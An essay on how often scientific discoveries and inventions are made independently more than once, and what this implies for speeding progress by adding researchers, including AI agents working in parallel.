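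Someone can make a discovery before there is demand for it. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani tells of the French chemist Édouard Benedictus, who dropped a flask in the early 1900s and saw that it cracked without falling apart, because a dried film of collodion held the pieces together. He put the flask in a cupboard and took it out only when motorists needed safer windscreens.

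The Roots of Progress considers waits of several decades normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, even after an invention's prerequisites were in place. People have to get the idea, finish what they are doing, find money and try things that fail. The essay explains every delay its author could think of, and one reader objected that it could explain any delay by appealing to social conditions. The objection is fair, because a hidden prerequisite is a good explanation only if we can date it separately from the invention. A historian could test whether flag signalling depended on telescopes by looking up when each navy began carrying them and whether signal codes followed, but "society was not ready" can't be checked this way.

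The possible explanations also imply different things about prerequisite chains. If naval signalling had to wait for telescopes, the chain was longer than it had seemed, and more inventors of flag codes would not have helped. If the cause was a missing market, or people were just slow to get round to it, the chain was complete and the remaining delay was search time. Much of what The Roots of Progress calls normal is of this second kind.

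### Discoveries with no near rival

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, struck by how continuous scientific progress seemed, asked for examples of the advances most ahead of their time. He wanted discoveries that would have come much later without the person who made them, relative to the pace of progress at the time, so a ten-year lead in the twentieth century might count as much as a fifty-year lead in ancient Greece. In 2024 John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and received many more suggestions. Both lists are nominations, mostly from non-historians, so we can't use them to estimate how common such discoveries are, but the arguments over individual cases are more useful.

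Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is probably the strongest candidate for a discovery that depended on one person. The special theory of 1905 is a weaker candidate because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of its mathematics, and Einstein himself later called it ripe for discovery. The mathematician David Hilbert raced Einstein to the final equations of the general theory in November 1915 and finished at almost the same time, which is the usual objection to this example. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer. The principle behind it dated from 1907, and Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published the idea of curved spacetime in 1913. Hilbert could have replaced Einstein for the last step, but this does not show that anyone else would have taken the earlier ones. Some physicists think those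 steps would have come decades later without Einstein, but this is only a guess.

Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, is another popular example. He founded a field and settled many of its main questions in one paper, which would ordinarily take several people a decade or so. Yet parts of the paper were multiples. Several other engineers published versions of his formula for the capacity of a noisy channel in the same year, but they lacked his proof that clever coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below that capacity. Patinkin's test seems right here, because the proof was both the paper's central message and the part later engineers most needed.

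Other candidates are weaker. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, about half a century before most geologists agreed, but he was not alone. Frank Taylor, an American, had published a similar theory in 1910. The evidence that finally persuaded geologists came from magnetic stripes on the sea floor, and these too were explained independently more than once. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same explanation as Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, but journals rejected his paper.

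The history of green fluorescent protein, which biologists attach to other proteins to make them visible in living cells, includes both a singleton and a multiple. Osamu Shimomura came across the protein around 1960 while studying how a jellyfish glows, a subject that interested almost nobody. After other scientists isolated its gene in 1992, several laboratories tried it as a marker at about the same time. Its use as a marker was close to inevitable by then, but it depended on Shimomura's discovery, which may not have been inevitable.

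Some singletons came late rather than early. In 1899 Frank Morley found that if one divides each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the neighbouring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Greek geometers could have understood the statement, yet mathematicians had missed it for two thousand years, and without Morley they might well have missed it for many more. A longer delay would have had little effect because hardly anything depends on the theorem, so a discovery can be highly contingent and still matter little to a prerequisite chain.

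### How to tell whether anyone else was close

For most of these candidates, nobody can observe whether others would have made the discovery independently, because publication made it known to them. Physicists learned of general relativity from Einstein's work, so we can't observe how long they would have taken to find it without him. Merton would have counted the theory as a forestalled multiple.

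Better evidence comes from places that the news didn't reach. Greek philosophers had concluded by the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere. Chinese astronomers watched the sky carefully for the next two thousand years, yet most still took the Earth to be flat when Jesuit missionaries brought the Greek view in the late sixteenth century. That is a long test with many able people in it, and it counts strongly against the idea that observation alone would soon have led anyone to the answer. (Soviet and American mathematicians, whom the Cold War partly separated, provide a shorter test with far more discoveries.)

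Neglect can have the same effect as distance. In the 1940s the geneticist Barbara McClintock inferred from the colours of maize kernels that some genes move around on the chromosomes. Most of her colleagues made little use of the idea. In the late 1960s other scientists came across mobile pieces of DNA in bacteria through separate experiments. Without McClintock, biologists might have discovered some twenty years later that genes move, but they would perhaps have begun using the idea at almost the same time.

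Gregor Mendel's work is the best-known case of neglect. Between 1856 and 1863 he grew some 28,000 pea plants and counted how traits passed between generations. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. In the following generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost exactly three to one. To explain this, he proposed that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes on one of them at random. The work required peas, patience and simple arithmetic, but it took an unusual person to combine them. Few botanists of the time counted anything, whereas Mendel had studied physics in Vienna.

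Plant breeding was common and many people were curious about heredity, yet apparently nobody else worked out its rules until the end of the century, 35 years after Mendel. This delay is the important evidence for the contingency view.

Defenders of the inevitability view point to 1900, when de Vries, Correns and Tschermak all reported Mendel's rules, 35 years after he first presented them. If three people each independently made the discovery in a random year of those 35, the chance of all three doing so in the same year would be 1 in 35², or 1 in 1,225. Presumably the discovery had become more likely by 1900, since biologists had seen chromosomes divide and many suspected that heredity worked through separate units in the cell.

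The simultaneous rediscovery of Mendel's rules in 1900 is less impressive in detail. De Vries, Correns and Tschermak had run their crosses over several years in the 1890s, and only their papers coincided. Correns hurried his into print as soon as he saw the one by de Vries, and his surviving notes record that he had read Mendel by 1896. Historians doubt that Tschermak fully understood the rules in 1900, so at most two of the rediscoveries look solid, and neither was clearly independent of Mendel.

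Although Mendel was very hard to replace as a discoverer, he had little effect on when genetics began. The science grew from the papers of 1900, and it would probably have started within a few years of that date if he had never lived. His readers' choices may have mattered more. Mendel wrote repeatedly to Carl Nägeli, one of the leading botanists in Europe, who was unconvinced and encouraged him to work on hawkweeds. Hawkweeds often produce seed without fertilisation, so they don't follow Mendel's rules, and he spent years failing to reproduce his own result.

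## How often discoveries are made more than once

Lists of multiple discoveries can't show whether Bell, whose rival filed on the same day, is more typical than Mendel, who had no rival for decades, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Merton's 264 multiples could be out of 500 discoveries or 500,000. The length of a list also depends on how alike two discoveries have to be to count as the same, and *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) notes that Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list set off numerous debates about this.

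To estimate the rate, a researcher needs a defined set of discoveries chosen without regard to how many people made each one, a rule for deciding when two discoveries are the same, and a period in which a second discoverer could appear. The main estimates differ on all three, and they range from 0.02 per cent to more than half.

### Scientists who were beaten to a result

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of the 1,947 respondents, 63 per cent said that another scientist had beaten them to publishing a discovery at least once, and 16 per cent said it had happened more than once (Clancy). *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974) reports that about a third worried it would happen to their current work.

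Those figures cover whole careers. A more useful figure is the 1.2 per cent of respondents who had already been beaten on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk of being beaten was constant, which makes the risk over a whole project about 2.5 per cent.

At that rate, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. That seems like a lot for a sample that included young scientists, so the true risk was probably somewhat higher than 2.5 per cent. One likely reason for the underestimate is that scientists often drop a project when they learn that somebody has beaten them, so it is no longer their current one. On the other hand, respondents judged for themselves whether the other result was the same as theirs, and some may have counted a partial overlap.

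Structural biology allows a more objective count. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The deposit stays secret until its release, usually two to six months later. A second team that deposits a structure of the same protein during those months can't have copied the first team's structure from the archive.

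A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme and its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. The Irvine structure came out in June, while the Leiden paper was still under review, and the Leiden team added a note that the two results were essentially identical.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between teams working on the same structure from 1999 to 2017. These involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. After a team had deposited a structure, the chance that a rival would release the same one first was 2.9 per cent.

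This count leaves out some multiples. Hill and Stein dropped races in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart, and pairs that a journal published together, because they wanted a clear winner. Their main count also excludes teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's appeared. But the rate may still be higher than in most sciences. The question of a protein's structure has one right answer, and 91 per cent of the structures came from the same technique, X-ray crystallography. Structural biologists also had little chance to avoid duplicating each other's work, since 80 per cent of those in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated findings before publication.

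### Shared words and shared citations

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for simultaneous discoveries by tracking new technical terms. Evolutionary medicine applies evolutionary biology to health and borrows many of its ideas from other fields. The researchers used software to extract the terms from 6,456 papers by people interested in the subject, and noted which were new in each year from 2007 to 2011. According to Clancy, 3,488 of the new terms appeared again in at least one later year. More than one paper introduced 197 of these (5.6 per cent) in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 or 3 per cent is more plausible.

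Even the lower figure is little evidence of how often people make the same discovery. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that they count the arrival of an idea in this field, not the idea itself. They examined five terms that recurred in every later year, and judged 19 of the 22 papers that had introduced them to be independent. "Triglyceride", the name for the main component of natural fats, arrived in five separate papers in 2009. One was about the development of rats' lungs and another was about diet and metabolic disease in Samoa, so although the papers were independent, they hardly reported the same discovery.

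Bikard used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. If later authors keep citing two papers side by side in the same bracket, they are probably crediting both with the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and Clancy notes that the paired papers tend to have similar wording and close publication dates.

PubMed held about 29.3 million papers, so there was one pair for every 2,700. But the method can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Nobody seems to know how many papers meet these conditions. If one in ten did, there would be one pair for every 270 eligible papers, and if one in a hundred did, one for every 27. Hill and Stein add that the method misses any rival whose paper was never published or was rarely cited. Bikard built the collection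 to compare what happens to twin ideas, and it works better for that than for estimating a rate.

### Patents

Until 2013, American patents went to the first inventor, not the first applicant, and the Patent Office could hold a proceeding called an interference to decide between two people who claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, collected by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, with the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. Even if every interference was a real case of independent invention, the decisions equal about 0.02 per cent of those applications.

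That figure is probably far too low. An interference required both inventors to file applications claiming much the same thing, and an examiner to notice the overlap. An inventor who gave up after hearing of a rival's application, or who narrowed the claims to avoid a dispute, would not be counted.

Clancy also makes a rough estimate of later reinvention. Examiners used about 14 per cent of a sample of patents issued from 1999 to 2007 as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. At most 57 per cent of such rejections seem to have ended the application, so perhaps 8 per cent of patented inventions were reinvented within about a decade. This is about 400 times the interference figure. Clancy treats the 8 per cent estimate cautiously, because some later applicants may have been adapting a patent they had read, while others who could have reinvented something found the patent and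 never applied.

Inventors can also reach similar results because they have talked to each other. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied the engineers who develop mobile-phone standards. Records of 77 meetings show which of 939 participants were in the same room, and their firms patented almost everything they invented for the standards. Meeting in person made similar inventions up to about five times as likely, but many of these inventions would look independent to someone who had only the patent files.

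### Major inventions

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, counted only important inventions. He took about 190 from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found some for 105 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), at least two people had succeeded or come close.

The 38 per cent figure is the better guide to whether an inventor was replaceable, because the larger figure includes failed attempts and descriptions on paper if the idea could plausibly have worked. For example, Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough to build one. Among the successes, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

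Potter tried to exclude copying. He did not count Thomas Hancock as a second inventor of vulcanised rubber, for example, because Hancock apparently started work after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter usually accepted the word of historians who called two efforts independent, and many of his decisions were judgement calls. Historians have also searched harder for rivals to famous inventors than to obscure ones, and some rivals must have left no records.

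He found no clear difference between types of invention, such as chemical and electrical ones, and no clear change over time. His figures are high, but they don't support Lemley's statement that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors.

Besides counting different things, these studies gave a second discoverer very different amounts of time to appear.

| Source | What it counts | Time for a rival to appear | Result |
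|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists already beaten on their current project | The project so far | 1.2%, or about 2.5% per project |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures beaten to release | Usually 2 to 6 months | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues, as counted by Clancy | New terms that several papers brought into one field | The same calendar year | 5.6% |
| Bikard | Pairs of papers that share credit | No fixed limit | 10,927 pairs, but no usable rate |
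| Clancy, on interferences | Patent applications in a formal dispute over who was first | While a claim was open to dispute | 0.02% |
| Potter | Major inventions with several successes or near-successes | No fixed limit, sometimes decades | 38% |

### From a yearly rate to a twenty-year wait

A low rate of simultaneous discovery doesn't settle whether somebody else would have made a discovery eventually. Clancy gets from one to the other with a short calculation. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else will publish the same result in that time. If the first researcher drops the project and the others carry on as before, the chance that nobody publishes within 20 years is between

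0.97²⁰ = 54 per cent and 0.98²⁰ = 67 per cent.

On these assumptions, the discovery is more likely than not to remain unmade for two decades. If the project takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent covers both years, the chance that it remains unmade rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

The period that the rate covers matters a great deal, and for protein structures Clancy's choice of a year seems too long. Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent covers only the months between deposit and release. If those average four months, there are sixty such periods in 20 years, and the chance that nobody else succeeds is 0.971⁶⁰, or 17 per cent. If a structural biologist gave up, someone else would then probably solve the structure within 20 years. This calculation could overstate the long-run chance of that happening, because several teams often start when the same technique becomes available and finish at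 about the same time. The risk of being beaten would then be unusually high just as a team is finishing, and lower in later years.

Clancy accepts that the yearly chance may change. It might rise as related science develops and the missing result becomes easier to see, or fall if researchers move on to other subjects and no longer have a reason to look.

### Important problems attract more rivals

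The calculation also treats all discoveries alike, although researchers prefer some problems to others. In 2020, for instance, more than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

Protein structures provide the best evidence that this is a general pattern. Structures in Hill and Stein's races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. That comparison alone is inconclusive, because a race might itself draw attention to a protein. In a companion study, which Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from what scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether humans have it. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50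 times as many submissions as the median group.

Other evidence supports this. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and Clancy notes that this held even after accounting for how many papers they had written. Patents that their owners pay to renew, or that end up in court, are more likely than others to block a later application because it lacks novelty.

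If an important discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it in 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Clancy chose the 10 per cent as an illustration, and nobody has measured it. But important discoveries can have a high yearly chance even if the average for all discoveries is still 2 or 3 per cent. Suppose a tenth of problems have a 20 per cent chance of being solved each year and the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance, for an average of about 2.5 per cent. After 20 years, people will have solved about 99 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

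This would explain how Clancy can find so few multiples and Potter so many.

Scientists seem to overestimate their risk of being beaten to publication. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that somebody would publish before them. The average answer was 27 per cent. In the most comparable part of the archive, which included races for the top journals, the actual figure was 8 per cent. The biologists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind, but the gap is large, and it weakens Merton's argument that scientists' rush to publish shows that others are close behind them.

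### Communities cut off from each other

All these rates come from periods when news of discoveries travelled. Wars and closed borders provide a more direct test of what people would have discovered on their own.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy summarises, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late during the First World War. The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by 85 per cent. To see whether the two sides still worked on the same things, the researchers translated paper titles into English and measured how similar their topics were. Before the war, an American paper was about as similar to the closest German and Austrian papers as to the closest American ones. From 1914, the two sides' papers grew less similar every year until the war ended. The gap then stopped widening but didn't fully close.

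If the knowledge of 1914 had largely determined what scientists would do next, two groups who had been reading the same journals should have stayed on similar topics for at least a few years. Instead, they separated quickly, which suggests that scientists choose problems partly by following each other's latest work, and that some multiples happen because the co-discoverers read the same papers. This evidence is limited, though, because each government also wanted particular things from its scientists during the war, and two groups can publish on different topics for four years and still be able to make each other's discoveries later.

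The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Clancy draws on Borjas and Doran's study of what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. Andrei Kolmogorov had been developing important results in probability since the 1930s, and over four decades he drew many of the best young Soviet mathematicians to Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, opened up the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than one would expect from the size of their profession. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him and everyone he had asked in America for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

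So able people can leave a discoverable result alone for decades. But if the 2 to 3 per cent figure applied to all mathematics, and Soviet and American mathematicians had been completely separated, most Soviet results should have been new to Americans and should have transformed American mathematics when they arrived. Borjas and Doran found large effects on American mathematicians' careers, but little change in the total number of papers or citations to them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or that Americans may have found them independently.

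Some discoveries were certainly made independently in the Soviet Union and the West. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each showed that certain search problems are as hard as any in a very large class, a result central to the theory of computation. In the 1960s, Kolmogorov and the American Ray Solomonoff each thought of measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But these are famous cases, so they don't show how often such duplication happened. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that didn't reach the West and count how many of their results Western mathematicians had also found. As far as he knew, nobody had done this.

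### Discoveries whose importance shows only afterwards

Clancy thinks it quite plausible that if a randomly chosen paper had never been written, nobody else would have produced it within 20 years. But if many people could see that an idea was going to matter, he thinks somebody else would probably have come up with it in that time. The evidence supports this contrast better than it supports any particular number, because the rates vary so much with the method.

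Losing most small discoveries would do little harm if we could always tell in advance which ones would matter. But some discoveries that turn out to matter a great deal don't look promising at first, like the green fluorescent protein Shimomura found in a jellyfish. These are the most likely to be missed, because few people are working on them.

Potter doubts that this is much of a danger. His list has a high rate of multiples even though it includes inventions and discoveries that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction. But the list can't include anything that everyone missed. A high average could also hide a low rate among the items that nobody expected to matter, and Potter calls his evidence weak for this reason. To improve it, he would have to sort the inventions by how important they seemed before anyone made them, which he expects to be very difficult.

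## What repeated discovery implies about adding researchers

Doubling the number of researchers in a field will probably save little time if its discoveries are often multiples, but it could save a great deal if multiples are rare. These conclusions come from a simple model. Merton never worked out how many researchers a problem needs, and lists of multiples don't directly show how much time extra researchers would save.

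### A model of a chain

The model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real science. A chain has k steps, which researchers must complete in order. Step i takes an irreducible time tᵢ plus a search time that depends on N, the number of researchers. If each researcher makes the discovery at a rate of rᵢ per year, the search lasts 1/(rᵢN) years on average. The expected time for the whole chain is the sum over all k steps:

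T = Σ (tᵢ + 1/(rᵢN))

Doubling N halves the search time of every step and leaves the irreducible time as it was.

The product rN also determines how often discoveries are multiples. After somebody makes a discovery, the others keep searching until the communication lag, L, has passed. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in that time is about

1 − e^(−rNL)

If the lag is L and a share p of discoveries are multiples, the average search time is L / −ln(1 − p).

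If a chain has ten steps, each with an irreducible time of 2 years and a communication lag of 1 year, and half the steps are multiples, then the discovery rate rN is 0.693 per year. The search for each discovery averages 1.44 years, and the whole chain takes 34.4 years. Doubling the number of researchers cuts this to 27.2 years, about a fifth less.

Suppose that only 3 per cent of the steps are multiples, the top of the 2 to 3 per cent range that Clancy considers typical. The search for each discovery then averages 32.8 years, and the chain takes 348 years. Doubling the researchers cuts this by nearly half, to 184 years.

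| | Half the steps are multiples | 3% of the steps are multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Average search time per step | 1.44 years | 32.8 years |
| Whole chain with N researchers | 34.4 years | 348 years |
| With 2N | 27.2 years | 184 years |
| With 10N | 21.4 years | 53 years |
| With unlimited researchers | 20 years | 20 years |

The famous multiples suggest that adding researchers can't speed up science, which is roughly right for crowded problems. If half of all discoveries have a second discoverer within a year, many people are already close to each one, and newcomers can save only part of a short wait. Where only 3 per cent do, each discovery waits for decades because hardly anybody is likely to make it soon. Extra researchers help most on these problems, which seldom appear on lists of multiples.

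Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. Speeding up a fraction f of the work by a factor S makes the whole job go 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. In his example, speeding up 40 per cent of the work ninetyfold makes the whole job only about 65 per cent faster. The chain in which half the steps are multiples is similar, since search takes up 42 per cent of its time. In the other chain, search takes up 94 per cent of the time, so unlimited researchers could complete it about 17 times as fast.

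These figures depend heavily on the lag. If 3 per cent of discoveries are multiples, the average search time is 33 years when news takes a year to spread, but 11 years when it takes four months. A field that shares its results quickly will have few multiples even if it is crowded. If the number of researchers doubles while the lag halves, discoveries will come sooner but the share of multiples won't change. This may be one reason Potter found no clear trend in multiple invention between 1800 and 1970.

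### What a count of multiples leaves open

The formula for multiples includes neither k nor t. If half the discoveries in a field are multiples and the lag is a year, the search averages 1.44 years however many steps the chain has.

The irreducible time could also be almost anything. If each of the ten steps had an irreducible time of five weeks (0.1 years), doubling the researchers would nearly halve the total, from 15.4 years to 8.2. With an irreducible time of 20 years per step, doubling them would cut the total only from 214 years to 207. A historian would find the same share of multiples in both chains.

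Evidence about which delays extra researchers cannot shorten has to come from the research itself. Mendel had to grow one generation of peas before he could breed the next. No number of assistants could have made the plants grow faster, though they could have helped his search by growing more varieties at once.

The benefit of adding researchers also depends on when the irreducible time comes. If researchers need two years of experiments to confirm an idea before they announce it, their rivals have three years to get the same idea instead of one. A field in which half the discoveries are multiples would then have an average search time of 4.3 years. Doubling the researchers would cut the ten-step chain from 63 years to 42, a saving of a third. The same share of multiples therefore implies a larger benefit from extra people in slow experimental fields than in fields where researchers can publish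 an idea at once.

### Whether extra researchers speed up only the last step

On any given day, extra researchers mainly speed up the last step, because someone who joins a field can work only on problems whose prerequisites already exist.

Adding researchers can shorten the search for every step in a chain. With more mathematicians at work before Descartes, for example, someone might have found sooner how to write curves as equations. In a chain of ten steps, if half the steps are multiples, doubling the researchers for the tenth step alone saves about 0.7 years. Doubling them from the start saves 7.2 years, because it shortens all ten searches. If 3 per cent are multiples, the savings are 16 years and 164 years.

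In the model, adding researchers can greatly speed up the last step while barely speeding up the earlier ones, but only if the last step requires a much longer search than they do.

Only the claim's point about timing holds. Researchers who join after eight of the ten steps are done can shorten only the last two. If half the steps are multiples, doubling the workforce at that stage saves 1.4 years. An earlier doubling would also have saved 5.8 years on the first eight steps, and no later increase can recover that time.

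### Branches and uneven steps

Few fields are a single chain. Suppose the ten discoveries form two branches of five, and a later result needs both. Suppose also that half the discoveries would be multiples if everyone worked on the same step. If the researchers split evenly between the branches, each search takes twice as long because half as many people work on it, but the two branches advance at the same time. One branch takes an average of 24.4 years, and the slower of the two takes an average of about 28 years, compared with 34.4 for the single chain.

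Doubling the researchers cuts the 28 years to about 19, saving roughly a third instead of a fifth. The amount of searching is unchanged, but branching has halved the irreducible time from 20 years to 10. So a field with many results and little serial depth gains more from extra people than a chain of the same size does.

A field may also have several routes to the same result and need only one of them. If one of two routes is a dead end and nobody knows which, a small field that puts everyone on one route has an even chance of picking the dead end. A larger field can try both. The simple model leaves out this benefit.

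A count of multiples can be very misleading when the steps are unequal, because nearly all the multiples may come from easy steps while much of the waiting is for a hard one. If a rival has an even chance of making the same discovery in nine of the ten steps, but only a 3 per cent chance in the tenth, about 45 per cent of the steps would be multiples on average. Using that average in the model gives about 37 years for the chain, but it would really take 66, half of them spent searching for the one hard discovery. Doubling the researchers would save 23 years rather than the 8 calculated from the average.

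### Unequal researchers and researchers who think alike

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Suppose instead that one person in a field of a hundred is as likely to make the next discovery as the other 99 together, and that the average search still takes 1.44 years. Adding another 99 ordinary researchers would cut the average to 0.96 years. Adding a second exceptional researcher as well would cut it to 0.72 years.

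The star would also make the field look less crowded than it is. The star would be first to half the discoveries, and the chance that one of the others would repeat each of these within a year is only 29 per cent. Overall, about 40 per cent of discoveries would be multiples, instead of 50 per cent.

When researchers think alike, they solve fewer problems, but a larger share of their discoveries are multiples. Suppose a given approach to a problem has a one-in-ten chance of working. If ten researchers each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and about two in five of the discoveries will be multiples. If all ten try the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so every discovery is a multiple, but the chance of solving the problem is only 10 per cent.

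A high rate of simultaneous independent discovery may mean that a field has many researchers who would each soon make the same discoveries, or that its researchers think so alike that they are effectively one person. In both cases, another researcher of the same kind adds little. But where everybody thinks alike, one person with a different approach could add a great deal.

A July 2026 case in unclonable encryption comes close to this extreme. Unclonable encryption uses quantum particles to encode a message so that an eavesdropper can't split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is revealed. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted a proof that an efficient version exists without extra assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later.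 According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the result covers a single bit sent once, and neither team knew of the other.

This is a multiple by Merton's definition, but Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month. It also reports that both teams credited their central ideas to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai ran it through a system that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions.

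Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. The encryption scheme was close to one that Anne Broadbent and others had published earlier in 2026, so part of the groundwork was new as well. Once OpenAI had released the model, though, anyone who asked it the question carefully enough might have got the proof, so Ananth half expected that others would find it too. Adding a third team with the same model would hardly have produced the result any sooner.

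### Trammell on the limits of parallel research

If people can run thousands of copies of an AI as researchers, the model's assumption that N can grow without limit becomes important. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this assumption is wrong.

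He starts from a difference between factories and research. A company that doubles its labour and equipment can make at least twice as many goods by duplicating what it already does. Two research teams that do the same work produce the same idea twice, which is worth hardly more than producing it once. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

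In standard economic models of growth, each extra researcher can add less than the one before, but enough researchers can still make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

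He therefore proposes a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets people divide research and put it back together. Examples would be a good simulator of the factory, on which engineers could test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

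This puts a ceiling on the useful value of N. Suppose 3 per cent of steps are multiples and the field can use at most four times its present number of researchers. The chain would then take at least 102 years, far more than the 20 years of irreducible time, unless somebody found a better way to organise the work.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. The low rates of multiples that Clancy collected fit this view, since they suggest that most problems have few people near a solution. But if AI takes over research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the means of coordinating them. Trammell expects progress to keep accelerating if those means improve quickly enough. If they improve slowly, automation might raise the growth rate only once.

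One of the two bottlenecks he names for research on AI itself is the serial depth of experiments. Training an AI model involves long series of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More computers can run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. The minimum time for the chain therefore depends on the tools available. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly calls the time taken by each cycle of AI improving AI a neglected parameter.

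The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions. Copies of one AI model have some advantages, because they can share code and records without years of training. But their biases are highly correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, although he admits they are much less varied today.

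Trammell's argument shows that there is some limit to how much parallel work can speed up progress, since nobody thinks a billion engineers could double a factory's output in ten minutes. It doesn't show where the limit is, and he says hardly anyone has studied this. To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same fixed time to work on it. The problem could be making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination software raises that size. The time is fixed because progress also slows as the easier improvements run out, which would otherwise look like a limit on parallel work.

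### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several recent experiments come close to the one Trammell proposed. In one of them, *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave groups of AI agents six hours to rebuild well-known programs without access to the internet or the original code. The agents chose their own tasks, announced them to avoid duplication and merged their work into a common version. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, a single agent's version passed 19.3 per cent of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7 per cent, 32 reached 26.5 per cent and 128 reached 28.8 per cent.

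On one of the programs, pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the researchers used up to 1,024 agents. One agent scored 33.9 per cent, 128 scored 50.9 and 1,024 scored 55.1. Larger groups were also faster. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30 per cent of the tests, while 128 agents did so within 30 minutes. The speedup was large, but far from proportional to the sixteenfold increase in agents.

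Adding agents still helped at a thousand, but only slightly. Rebuilding a program is a fairly favourable case for adding agents, because different agents can write its many parts at once and everybody knows that a solution exists. It involves little of the search for an unknown idea that makes a discovery take decades.

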